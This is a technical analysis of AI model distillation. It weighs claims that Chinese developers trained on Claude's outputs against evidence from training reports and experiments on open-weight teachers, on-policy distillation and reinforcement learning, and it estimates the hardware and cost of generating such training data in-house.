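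Lambert also doubts that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, although the US agencies say that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train it. His reason is that there was so little time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, as the blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot could have fitted in a late round of fine-tuning, but Fable 5 can't have influenced most of K3's training.

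### Anthropic's claim about uplift

In February Anthropic said that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. It also says that a developer can gain a significant boost in capability from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

The experiments support the idea that a small dataset can substantially improve a model. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.7% on Raoof and colleagues' three main tests before training and about 18% after learning from 10,000 of GLM-4.7's trajectories. Anthropic counts exchanges, and each trajectory contains several, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. But at ten exchanges per trajectory, even the full dataset of 100,000 trajectories would contain 1 million exchanges, less than 1% of the 151 million that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

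However, the teacher in that experiment was an open-weight model. The experiment shows that a developer can gain a lot from relatively few examples, but it gives no reason to think that those examples have to come from Claude.

Anthropic's own test compared a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning with one trained on summaries. Because both students learned from Opus, the test doesn't show how much a closed teacher adds. To measure that, Anthropic would have to train a third student on an open-weight model's answers to the same tasks.

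Anthropic's September report already uses this kind of definition for cyberattacks, describing uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. For distillation, the equivalent would be the student's score with Claude's data minus its score with the best data the developer could have generated itself. The difference could be large in a domain like CritPt physics and close to zero in school maths.

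### How far behind the open models are

The gap between the best open and closed models depends on how one measures it. One measure is an index from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates a single capability figure for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which reflects how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability *C* should then score about

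score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and the method looks for the values that best fit all the results together.

In July, scaling01 applied this method to Epoch AI's early results for K3, which covered only a few benchmarks. K3's estimated score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, compared with 160 for Fable 5. That puts K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the closed frontier, close to Interconnects' estimate of three to five months.

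The gap on the Artificial Analysis index, also measured by comparing release dates, was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. That index gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general capability. Both estimates date from the first days after K3's release, and newer closed models have come out since.

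The gap between open and closed models varies a lot by skill, so a developer limited to open-weight teachers won't necessarily stay about five months behind in the particular skills it teaches. According to scaling01, K3 is level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it trails GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. K3 might therefore be as good a teacher as any for writing chip code, but a poor choice for hard maths.

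A student can also improve after it has learned what it can from a teacher. Raoof and colleagues trained one of their 8-billion-parameter students with a round of reinforcement learning on programming problems with automatic tests. Its average on the three main benchmarks rose from 15.1% to 21.7% without any more answers from GLM-4.7.

Finally, the gap measures models' performance, which the experiments show is a poor guide to how well they teach. GPT-5.3-Codex, the closed model that K3 has just overtaken on scaling01's estimate, was the strongest model in Raoof and colleagues' comparison, but its students came last.

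## Training reports: which stages run on the developer's own weights

In nearly all of those experiments, a teacher wrote the answers and a student learned to reproduce them. A full training run has several other stages, and in most of them the developer's own model writes the data. Developers of open-weight models often publish technical reports that describe each stage, including where they used an outside teacher (a model from another developer). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training, so the pattern below may not hold for them.

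Training starts with pretraining on trillions of tokens. Many developers follow it with mid-training, on a smaller mix with extra code and reasoning. Everything after that is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. A typical 2026 recipe looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What writes the generated data | Outside teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
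| Pretraining and mid-training | Any capable model, which rewrites human text or adds to it | Optional |
| First SFT | An outside teacher or the developer's earlier models | Usual, but optional for developers with strong models of their own |
| RL | The model in training | Absent from the writing, optional for choosing problems and grading |
| SFT on the model's own best attempts | The developer's model after some RL | Absent |
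| Merging specialist models | The student, while specialist versions of it score the text | Absent, though a specialist may have learned from one earlier |
| Final polishing | The nearly finished model | Absent |

### Pretraining text

The fullest account of these stages is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a 550-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens and had two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models write some of the text. The 30-billion-parameter one turned facts from Wikipedia into quiz questions, and the larger one wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases, among other things. A model smaller than Ultra improved from 40% to 50% on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, when NVIDIA added the quiz questions to the last 100 billion tokens of its training.

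Xiaomi reports in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that about 5% of a four-trillion-token mid-training stage was synthetic reasoning. That is about 200 billion tokens, ten times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset, and Xiaomi doesn't name the model that generated them. Z.ai was more cautious and, according to *GLM-5* (2026), filtered AI-generated text out of at least part of its pretraining corpus, although it later added synthetic records of agentic work.

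### The first round of SFT

Outside teachers are most common in the first round of SFT. NVIDIA used them for almost every skill, and these are some of the larger datasets it prepared:

| Skill | Teacher | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, apart from proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it | 3.7 million |
| Competitive programming | gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 million |
| Circuit design | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | 1.2 million |
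| Command-line tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 370,000 |
| Code for Nvidia chips | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | 100,000 |

These add up to about 8.9 million examples. The SFT run could use up to 70 billion tokens. All the teachers in the table are open-weight, so NVIDIA could have run them all on its own hardware. NVIDIA also used MiniMax and GLM models, which are open-weight too. Adding these two cases to the earlier count of developers' disclosures would lower the closed share from 29% to 25%.

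Inkling's first SFT followed the same pattern, with Kimi K2.5 among its teachers, but a developer with strong models of its own can skip the outside teacher. Xiaomi reports that its "in-house domain-specialized model checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model) generated the answers for millions of SFT examples. That report came out in January 2026, before the traffic to Claude that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. But Xiaomi's statement covers only the last step, and the in-house models may have learned from another developer's models.

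### Rollouts and rejection sampling

In RL the model in training writes all the attempts. Suppose it tries the coat problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, then compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then makes every token of the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

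NVIDIA generated 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 8,192 rollouts, for every batch of its main RL stage. It capped each rollout at 48,000 tokens and later at 64,000. At the higher cap, a batch could contain about half a billion tokens.

Claude or K3 couldn't write these attempts for the developer, because the method adjusts how likely the model is to repeat its own attempts. Training on another model's successes would be SFT again. Outside models can still help in other ways, such as choosing the problems. For maths and science, Z.ai kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. OpenAI and Google might have seen these problems, but they would have had no record of the rollouts that GLM-5 then produced.

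An outside model can also influence training by grading the outputs of the model being trained. Some developers use their own models for this step too. DeepSeek had V4 judge its own outputs on tasks that a program can't check, and NVIDIA trained a judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra. Xiaomi used "an advanced LLM judge" that it doesn't name.

Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for RL shows that some developers use outside models at this stage. Lambert thinks this had little effect, because grading during RL is messy and the strongest closed models cost too much to use that way. Lambert also thinks DeepSeek's "very small numbers of samples" probably served to start an internal model or a small experiment. That was a reasonable reading in August, but the count for DeepSeek in Anthropic's September report was about 80 times the earlier one, which makes "very small" harder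 to rely on. The new count includes other uses, so it doesn't show that Claude did much grading.

Developers also turn rollouts into SFT data through rejection sampling. The model makes many attempts, a checker rejects the bad ones, and the developer trains on the rest. In the coat problem, that means keeping the 4 correct solutions and discarding the other 12. DeepSeek did this midway through training R1. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a discussion between Lambert and another former Olmo researcher, lists R1's stages as a first SFT, RL on reasoning, SFT on filtered attempts, and a final round of RL. Developers can also use rejection sampling on an outside teacher's output, as NVIDIA did with gpt-oss-120b's programming solutions.

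### On-policy distillation

RL on many skills at once causes trouble, because training that improves a model's coding can make its maths worse. In 2026 many developers adopted a workaround. They make several copies of a model, train each copy with RL on one skill, and then merge what these specialists have learned into a single student. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method that Xiaomi used for this, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Each training step goes as follows:

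1. The program picks a batch of problems from all the skills.
2. The student writes an attempt at each one.
3. The program sends each attempt to the specialist for that skill.
4. The specialist reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
5. The program adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the specialist's.

The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

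loss = Σⱼ Σₖ *p*(*k* | *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁) log [*p*(*k* | *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁) / *q*(*k* | *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)]

As before, *s* is the problem, *p* is the student's probability, *q* is the teacher's and *k* runs over the vocabulary. Here *y*ⱼ is the *j*-th token the student wrote, whereas SFT uses the teacher's tokens. "Reverse" means that the formula weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's.

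Suppose the student has written "The rise is 20% of" and only two tokens can come next, "100" and "80". The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is

0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03

If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

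Many developers use a shortcut that scores only the token the student wrote, using log *q* − log *p*. If the student wrote "100", the score is log 0.1 − log 0.7, or about −1.9, and training makes "100" less likely. If it wrote "80", the score is about +1.1, and training makes "80" more likely. Ordinary RL would instead give an attempt that went wrong at this token one low score for the whole solution, which wouldn't show where the mistake was.

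### Why text isn't enough

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* explains why SFT needs only the teacher's text. When the teacher writes the text, the gap between the two models at a token *u* is log *q*(*u*) − log *p*(*u*), where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. The student doesn't affect the first term, so training can ignore it and use −log *p*(*u*), the ordinary SFT loss. When the student writes the text, training needs log *q* to determine whether to make a token more or less likely, because the loss would otherwise contain nothing from the teacher.

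A closed API would therefore have to accept the student's text and return the teacher's probability for every token in it. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can get these probabilities quickly, because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can generate one. Ma and colleagues ran each specialist as a separate service and found that this added almost no time to training.

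Developers disagree about how many of the teacher's probabilities to match. DeepSeek matched them for the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at every position, because it considers the one-token shortcut noisy and often unstable. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a smaller agentic model, describes using the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens and lumping the rest together. NVIDIA tried matching more of the probabilities, got worse results on some agentic tests and went back to the one-token shortcut.

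Ma and colleagues compared several ways of merging three specialists into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a scale where 0 is the student before merging and 1 is the level of the specialists, on-policy distillation scored 0.94 and SFT on the specialists' written solutions scored 0.82. The gap was widest in software engineering. This is a single experiment by the people who developed the method, but it suggests that a teacher's text provides most of the benefit and that its probabilities are a useful addition.

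### Which developers use it

| Student | Teachers | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in maths, code, search and other skills | Merge the specialists |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Replace a stage of RL on mixed skills |
| GLM-5 | Its own checkpoints from earlier stages | Recover skills that later RL had weakened |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists, in two rounds | Merge the specialists |
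| Smaller Qwen3 models | A larger Qwen3 model | Train small models cheaply |

In all five cases the teachers and the student come from the same developer. As Hugging Face points out, most of these teachers are no bigger than their students but are better at one thing. The exception is Qwen3, which uses larger teachers. According to its report, on-policy distillation takes roughly a tenth of the GPU hours (processor time) that RL would need and gives better results. Distillation is probably faster partly because it needs fewer attempts. RL has to compare several attempts at each problem, whereas Z.ai needed only one because the teacher's probabilities provide the comparison.

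The merged models generally come close to their specialists. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 67.8% before merging and 73.4% after, compared with 74.2% for the specialist. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, its score rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, well short of the specialist's 51.7%.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists Kimi K3 among the models that used the method. According to Interconnects, Microsoft instead merged three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning on solutions they wrote, then did more RL. This approach also keeps the work on the developer's own models.

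NVIDIA also used its own model for final polishing. After merging, the nearly finished Nemotron generated about 768,000 responses (12,000 steps of 64). NVIDIA used them to train a small add-on that speeds up the model by predicting several tokens ahead. Hugging Face describes another variant, in which Cursor put a hint in the prompt of its Composer 2.5 model and used the model with the hint as the teacher for the same model without it.

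### Outside teachers at the merging stage

A developer could try to use a stronger outside model as one of the teachers. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at maths. The student scored as follows on AIME 2026, a maths competition:

| Maths teacher | AIME 2026 score |
| --- | --- |
| None (student before merging) | 54.5% |
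| Specialist made from the student | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, one-token shortcut | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, 64 likeliest tokens | 0.4% |

The stronger teacher made the student worse, even though both were Qwen models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two models write. The student wrote things that the teacher would rarely have written, so nearly all the feedback was negative.

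NVIDIA ran into the same problem with some specialists it had trained on different SFT data from the student's. It then gave the student a light round of SFT on the specialists' data before merging, which raised the student's score on GDPval, a test of office work, from 35.3 to 46.7. Similar preparation might make an outside open-weight teacher work, and it could also be part of why Qwen3's large teacher suited the smaller Qwen3 models.

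Outside teachers can influence this stage indirectly by training the specialists. NVIDIA trained its reasoning specialist on 40 billion tokens of synthetic text, largely from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used gpt-oss-120b to check many of the answers. Its office-work specialist learned from a "strong model" that NVIDIA doesn't name. If that model was closed, its provider could have seen those tasks but not the later merging.

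Little of DeepSeek's contribution seems to have reached the student this way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student scored 25.6 before merging and the reasoning specialist scored 32.1. After merging, the student scored 26.7, closing only 17% of the gap. According to NVIDIA, the specialist had learned lines of reasoning that the student rarely produced, so the specialist rarely got to score them. To pass on such knowledge, a developer probably has to train the student on the text directly.

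### Counting examples

Lambert puts typical SFT datasets on the order of one million prompts. Thinking Machines Lab reports more than 30 million rollouts for Inkling's RL. Together, these figures give about 30 rollouts per SFT example, with SFT making up about 3% of the total. The ratio is only illustrative because Lambert's figure isn't about Inkling. With the 8.9 million SFT examples in NVIDIA's larger datasets, the ratio would be little more than 3 to 1.

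A stage's share of the training examples also doesn't measure how much it contributes to the model's capability. An SFT example shows the student what to write at every token, while an RL rollout provides one score, or no training signal if every rollout in its group scores the same. Running SFT first can also make the RL examples more useful. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts per problem, it will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of the problems, and the rest will provide no training signal. If a small SFT dataset first raises its success rate to one in ten, that 1.6% becomes 81%. Even if the SFT dataset is only 3% of all the examples, the RL examples would be nearly useless without it.

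The developer could also build the first SFT dataset without a teacher. At 1,000 attempts per problem, the original model would solve 63% of the problems at least once, and those solutions could serve as the dataset. This takes more than 60 times as many attempts, so for problems that the model can solve at all, the outside teacher mainly saves computing time.

### How much the first SFT data matters

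The US agencies claim that distillation is the "core" of the accused companies' AI strategy. They base this claim on the scale of the campaigns, which can't show how good the companies' models would have been without the distilled data.

Some people who train models argue nearly the opposite, that distilled data mainly gives RL a starting point and most of the later gains come from RL on the model's own attempts. They think developers could replace the starting data by using rejection sampling or by paying human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. They say the bottleneck for developers is building good training tasks and reliable graders.

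In January 2025, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without SFT, and the model still learned to reason. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning in the full R1, so at least some of R1's starting data came from DeepSeek's own model.

R1-Zero is inconclusive evidence about 2026 models. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages, and DeepSeek still gave R1 a first round of SFT. R1-Zero was also trained mostly on maths and code, where a pretrained model already gets some answers right and a program can check them. The model would succeed by chance far less often on a computer task that takes a hundred steps. Even without SFT, other models still influence training, because pretraining text from the web contains plenty of their writing.

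NVIDIA's scores after each stage provide some more recent evidence:

| Test | After SFT | After RL | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
| OmniScience (avoiding made-up answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 |

After SFT, Nemotron 3 Ultra already had 96% of its final score in programming, a large share given that this data supposedly only gets RL started. In online search it had about a third of its final score, and almost all of its progress in avoiding making things up came after SFT. The importance of the first SFT data therefore varies greatly by skill. NVIDIA didn't run the recipe without SFT, so the table can't show how far RL would have got from a worse start.

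The table also weakens the agencies' case in one respect. NVIDIA's SFT data came from open-weight teachers, so a developer doesn't necessarily need a closed model to generate such data, even where it matters most.

Both claims can be true of Kimi K3. Moonshot may have used Claude's answers in K3's SFT, as the agencies allege, and *MOPD-Router* reports that K3 also went through on-policy distillation. Cutting off Moonshot's access to Claude would stop the SFT on Claude's answers but not the on-policy distillation.

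## Throughput and cost of generating the data oneself

A developer that stops buying Claude's answers has to generate the replacements on its own chips. Hardware probably doesn't limit the volume for the large companies that Anthropic accuses. DeepSeek's 2025 serving system could have generated as much text in 4 to 18 days, depending on the length of the answers, as Alibaba collected in the largest reported campaign. Generating the text would also usually have cost much less than buying it at an API's list price. The main difficulty is that training and paying customers need the same chips.

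### What sets the speed

A server has to hold all of a model's weights in its chips' memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, presumably because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, explains that the model barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300. That server has eight chips with 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in all, and needs much of the space left after loading the weights as working memory. Nvidia's B200 chips have a third less memory, so eight of them can't quite hold the weights and K3 needs sixteen.

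Moonshot AI's K3 can also run on older chips. The guide to running it on SGLang, another serving program, lists two eight-chip servers of H200s, four of H100s, or four of Huawei's Ascend chips. American export controls don't stop Chinese developers from buying the Huawei chips. One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working installation on two H200 servers.

Once the weights are loaded, speed depends mostly on how many requests the server handles at once. For each token the model generates, the chips must read the weights involved. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small networks called experts (896 in K3) and use only a few (16) for each token. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters per token, or about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

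If the server handles many requests together, it can read an expert once and use it for every request that needs it. With *n* requests that choose experts evenly, the share of experts that at least one of them needs is

share = 1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ

This is 68% for 64 requests and 99% for 256. With 256 requests, the server therefore reads almost all of the 1.56 terabytes at each step but produces 256 tokens, so it reads about 6 gigabytes per token instead of 52. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) makes the same point about DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and so needs many simultaneous users to run cheaply. A developer generating data can easily supply enough simultaneous requests, since it can have a million prompts waiting.

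vLLM reached 111 tokens per second with a single request on eight GB300 chips, which are closely related to the B300. OpenZeka ran K3 on one DGX B300 with 64 simultaneous requests and got about 1,800 tokens per second in total. Each request ran at 28 tokens per second, which might be too slow for interactive use but doesn't matter when generating a dataset.

Long contexts reduce the number of requests a server can hold in memory at once. For every request, the server keeps a key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested a B300 server running DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, enough for 8,600 requests of 5,000 tokens but only 430 of 100,000. K3's design eases the problem. According to LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, 69 of K3's 93 layers keep a record of fixed size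 however long the text gets. In the older Kimi K2.5, the cache grows in all 61 layers.

### Alibaba's campaign on DeepSeek's system

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures showing that its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, according to The Decoder. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each (a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China), or 1,814 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $87,072 a day.

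If each answer in Alibaba's three-month campaign of 151 million exchanges had 5,000 tokens, then

151 million × 5,000 = 755 billion tokens

755 billion ÷ 168 billion per day ≈ 4.5 days

At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Claude would have generated 15 billion tokens daily. That is 9% of what DeepSeek's system generated, and would take about 160 chips to produce.

The figure of 5,000 tokens per answer is an assumption, and Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 for the earlier campaigns. At 20,000 tokens per answer, the total would be about 3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's system would take 18 days to generate them, and the peak would require about 650 chips.

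These estimates include the processing of long prompts. DeepSeek's models processed 3.6 input tokens for each token they generated, so a 5,000-token answer comes with a prompt of about 18,000 tokens. Because nobody is waiting for the answers, the developer could also spread the work evenly over the three months and use about 90 chips instead of the 160 needed to match the peak.

Most SFT datasets are far smaller than this. DeepSeek's system could have generated the 10 billion tokens of OpenThoughts 3 in under an hour and a half, and the 70 billion tokens of Nemotron 3 Ultra's first SFT run in ten hours.

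A developer can reach these speeds without DeepSeek's private software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version that ran on 96 H100s in a commercial cloud. Each server generated 22,300 tokens per second, compared with 14,800 for DeepSeek's own, a figure that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The comparison somewhat favors LMSYS because its test used 2,000-token prompts, while the average context on DeepSeek's service was about 5,000 tokens.

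### Newer chips and a larger teacher

R1 and the first V3 are now old, and a developer in 2026 would want a better teacher on newer chips. In February, vLLM (2026) measured 2,816 output tokens per second per GB300 chip with DeepSeek-V3.2. That is 2.6 times the average of about 1,070 per chip in DeepSeek's 2025 system, although vLLM's test again used short prompts.

The same vLLM post reports that the GB300 is 20.8 times as fast as an H200. That would mean an H200 generates fewer than 150 tokens per second, which is hard to believe because DeepSeek got seven times as much from H800s. The H200 setup was probably poorly tuned.

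K3 is slower because it has almost three times as many active parameters as V3. How much slower is uncertain. OpenZeka's figure works out at about 230 tokens per second per chip, but 64 requests is a small batch. vLLM reports more than 2,000 per GB300 chip in its high-throughput setup without specifying whether this includes the tokens of the prompt. The table shows how many chips each figure implies for 3 million exchanges a day:

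| Teacher and chips | 5,000 tokens per answer | 20,000 tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, H800 | 160 | 650 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GB300 | 60 | 250 |
| Kimi K3, GB300, if vLLM's figure is output only | 90 | 350 |
| Kimi K3, B300, at OpenZeka's speed | 770 | 3,100 |

A serious developer would do better than the last row by spreading the model over more chips and running larger batches. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that Kimi K2.5 ran at 12,500 tokens per second per chip on a rack of 72 linked GB200s handling thousands of requests at once, compared with about 4,000 on ordinary B200 servers.

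### Long agentic prompts

Alibaba's campaign targeted agentic tasks, for which 5,000 tokens written and 18,000 read may be a poor guess. At each step of a task, an agent sends a new request containing everything that has happened so far. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar ratio in another set of logs, where the model read 260 stored tokens for every token it wrote.

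Processing all that text again at every step would take a great deal of compute, so servers keep the KV cache from the previous step. In *TraceLab* (2026), the median request took 119,000 tokens from the cache and had only 875 new ones. Without the cache, the server would have processed 137 times as many tokens. Self-hosted models can also use a cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) studied a company that moved its programmers from Claude Opus to a GLM model on its own premises, where the cache supplied 86% of the prompt tokens.

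Data generation might hit the cache even more often than ordinary use does. In *TraceLab*, most cache misses happened because a person took so long to reply that the server had already cleared the stored text. An automated pipeline doesn't wait for a person to reply, though a slow test suite could cause similar delays.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that K3 processes 8,047 tokens per second per GB300 chip on this kind of work, counting input tokens. At the median of 142,444 tokens per request, one chip completes an exchange about every 18 seconds, or roughly 4,900 a day. Three million exchanges a day would take about 610 chips. B200s processed 3,976 tokens per second each, so the same volume would take about 1,240 of them. These estimates use the median request as the average, so the chip counts may be too low if some requests were very long.

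The answers in this scenario are short. At 444 tokens each, 151 million of them would contain 67 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the first estimate, even though the job would need more chips. The answers Alibaba collected were probably longer, because it had Claude write out its reasoning. Still, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of text collected or the hardware needed to generate a replacement.

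### Cost compared with an API

DeepSeek's figures show what the same tokens from the same model cost to buy and to generate. A day's traffic would have cost customers $562,027 at R1's list prices, according to the text that Atlas Cloud reproduces. The hardware for that day cost $87,072, so buying the tokens would have been about 6.5 times as expensive as generating them.

The gap is wider for the best closed models. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens through Moonshot's API, and Interconnects describes it as cheaper than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table assumes $25 per million for a leading closed model. For K3 on a developer's own B300s, the table assumes about $2.20 per chip per hour, the rate that SemiAnalysis's cost estimates imply.

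| Source of the answers | Cost per million tokens written | Cost of 755 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 on H800s at $2 an hour | $0.52 | $0.4 million |
| Kimi K3 on B300s, at OpenZeka's speed | about $2.70 | about $2 million |
| Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API | $15 | $11.3 million |
| Closed model at an assumed $25 | $25 | $18.9 million |
| The same closed model from a reseller at 90% off | $2.50 | $1.9 million |

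The API and reseller rows leave out the charge for reading prompts, so the real difference is larger. Uren reported discounts of 70 to 90 percent on Claude in China. At 90 percent off (the last row), Claude's answers cost about the same as K3's from a server with a small batch. A developer who can get Claude that cheaply saves little by self-hosting, unless it runs K3 efficiently or already has idle chips. At 70 percent off, the price would be $7.50, and self-hosting would be clearly cheaper.

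For the long agentic prompts, SemiAnalysis estimates a cost of $0.08 per million tokens on GB300s, counting input tokens. At that rate, the whole campaign would cost about $1.7 million. Through a closed API, it would cost about $14 million, assuming prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The API figure also assumes that caching cuts the input cost by 88.6%, as it did for the company using Claude in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*.

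SemiAnalysis's rates are what the chips cost their owner. A developer who rents B300s will pay more, and one who owns them pays for them even when they are idle. DeepSeek avoids some of this idle time by serving users on all its machines during the day and moving some to research and training at night, when demand drops. Data generation would fit easily into those hours because a developer can stop and restart it at any time.

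### What real projects used

Several public projects have reported how much hardware they used to generate training data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compare four datasets of synthetic pretraining text, including their own, FinePhrase. The last column is simply the hours at $2 each:

| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
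| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 486 billion | 14,700 | $29,000 |
| SYNTH | A fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | $8,000 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | over $20,000 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | 352,000 | $700,000 |

Hugging Face's final run to generate FinePhrase took about six days on 100 H100s. It could use a small model because the task was to rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, questions and maths problems. In the team's experiments, models with more than about a billion parameters rarely produced better training text for this purpose.

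REWIRE generated 1.1 million tokens per chip-hour with Llama 3.3, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek's system averaged about 3.9 million with a model almost ten times the size, partly because that model uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Better serving software probably explains some of the difference too.

NVIDIA has worked on a larger scale, rephrasing two trillion tokens for the pretraining dataset Nemotron-CC, according to Niklaus and colleagues. Rephrasing that many tokens would take about 60,000 H100-hours at FinePhrase's speed and about 1.8 million at REWIRE's.

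Reasoning data needs a stronger model. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes four million reasoning traces that volunteers' machines around the world generated in three days. The run used 1,253 chips, of which 736 were H100s and H200s in eight-chip servers and many of the rest were consumer graphics cards. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the answers meant for supervised fine-tuning, while three smaller models attempted the tasks to gauge their difficulty.

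R1 was too big for many of these machines, so Prime Intellect split it into stages and had each machine pass its results to the next over the internet. The run averaged 1.3 million traces a day, nearly half of Alibaba's peak rate, although the smaller models wrote some of the traces. A developer can evidently generate a lot of data without a large cluster.

A start-up can get access to a few hundred data-centre chips. Prime Intellect used up to 512 H200s for reinforcement learning on its INTELLECT-3 model, according to the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*. That is more than three times the 160 H800s in the worked example.

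### What the arithmetic leaves out

Finding a recipe can take far more compute than generating the final dataset. Hugging Face used 12.7 GPU-years (about 111,000 GPU-hours) on 90 experiments to find the recipe for FinePhrase, more than seven times what generating the dataset took. A developer who buys Claude's answers has to experiment with prompts too, but one who runs an open-weight teacher also has to choose the teacher.

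Filtering removes much of what a teacher writes. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) began with two million traces from R1, some of them wrong, and the team kept 900,000 for SFT. Filtering alone doesn't undermine the comparison with Alibaba, since Anthropic also counted its 151 million exchanges before any filtering. It does affect the comparison if the open-weight teacher fails more often. If Claude solved 60% of a set of tasks and K3 solved 30%, a developer would need twice as many attempts from K3 for the same number of correct solutions, and so twice the chips.

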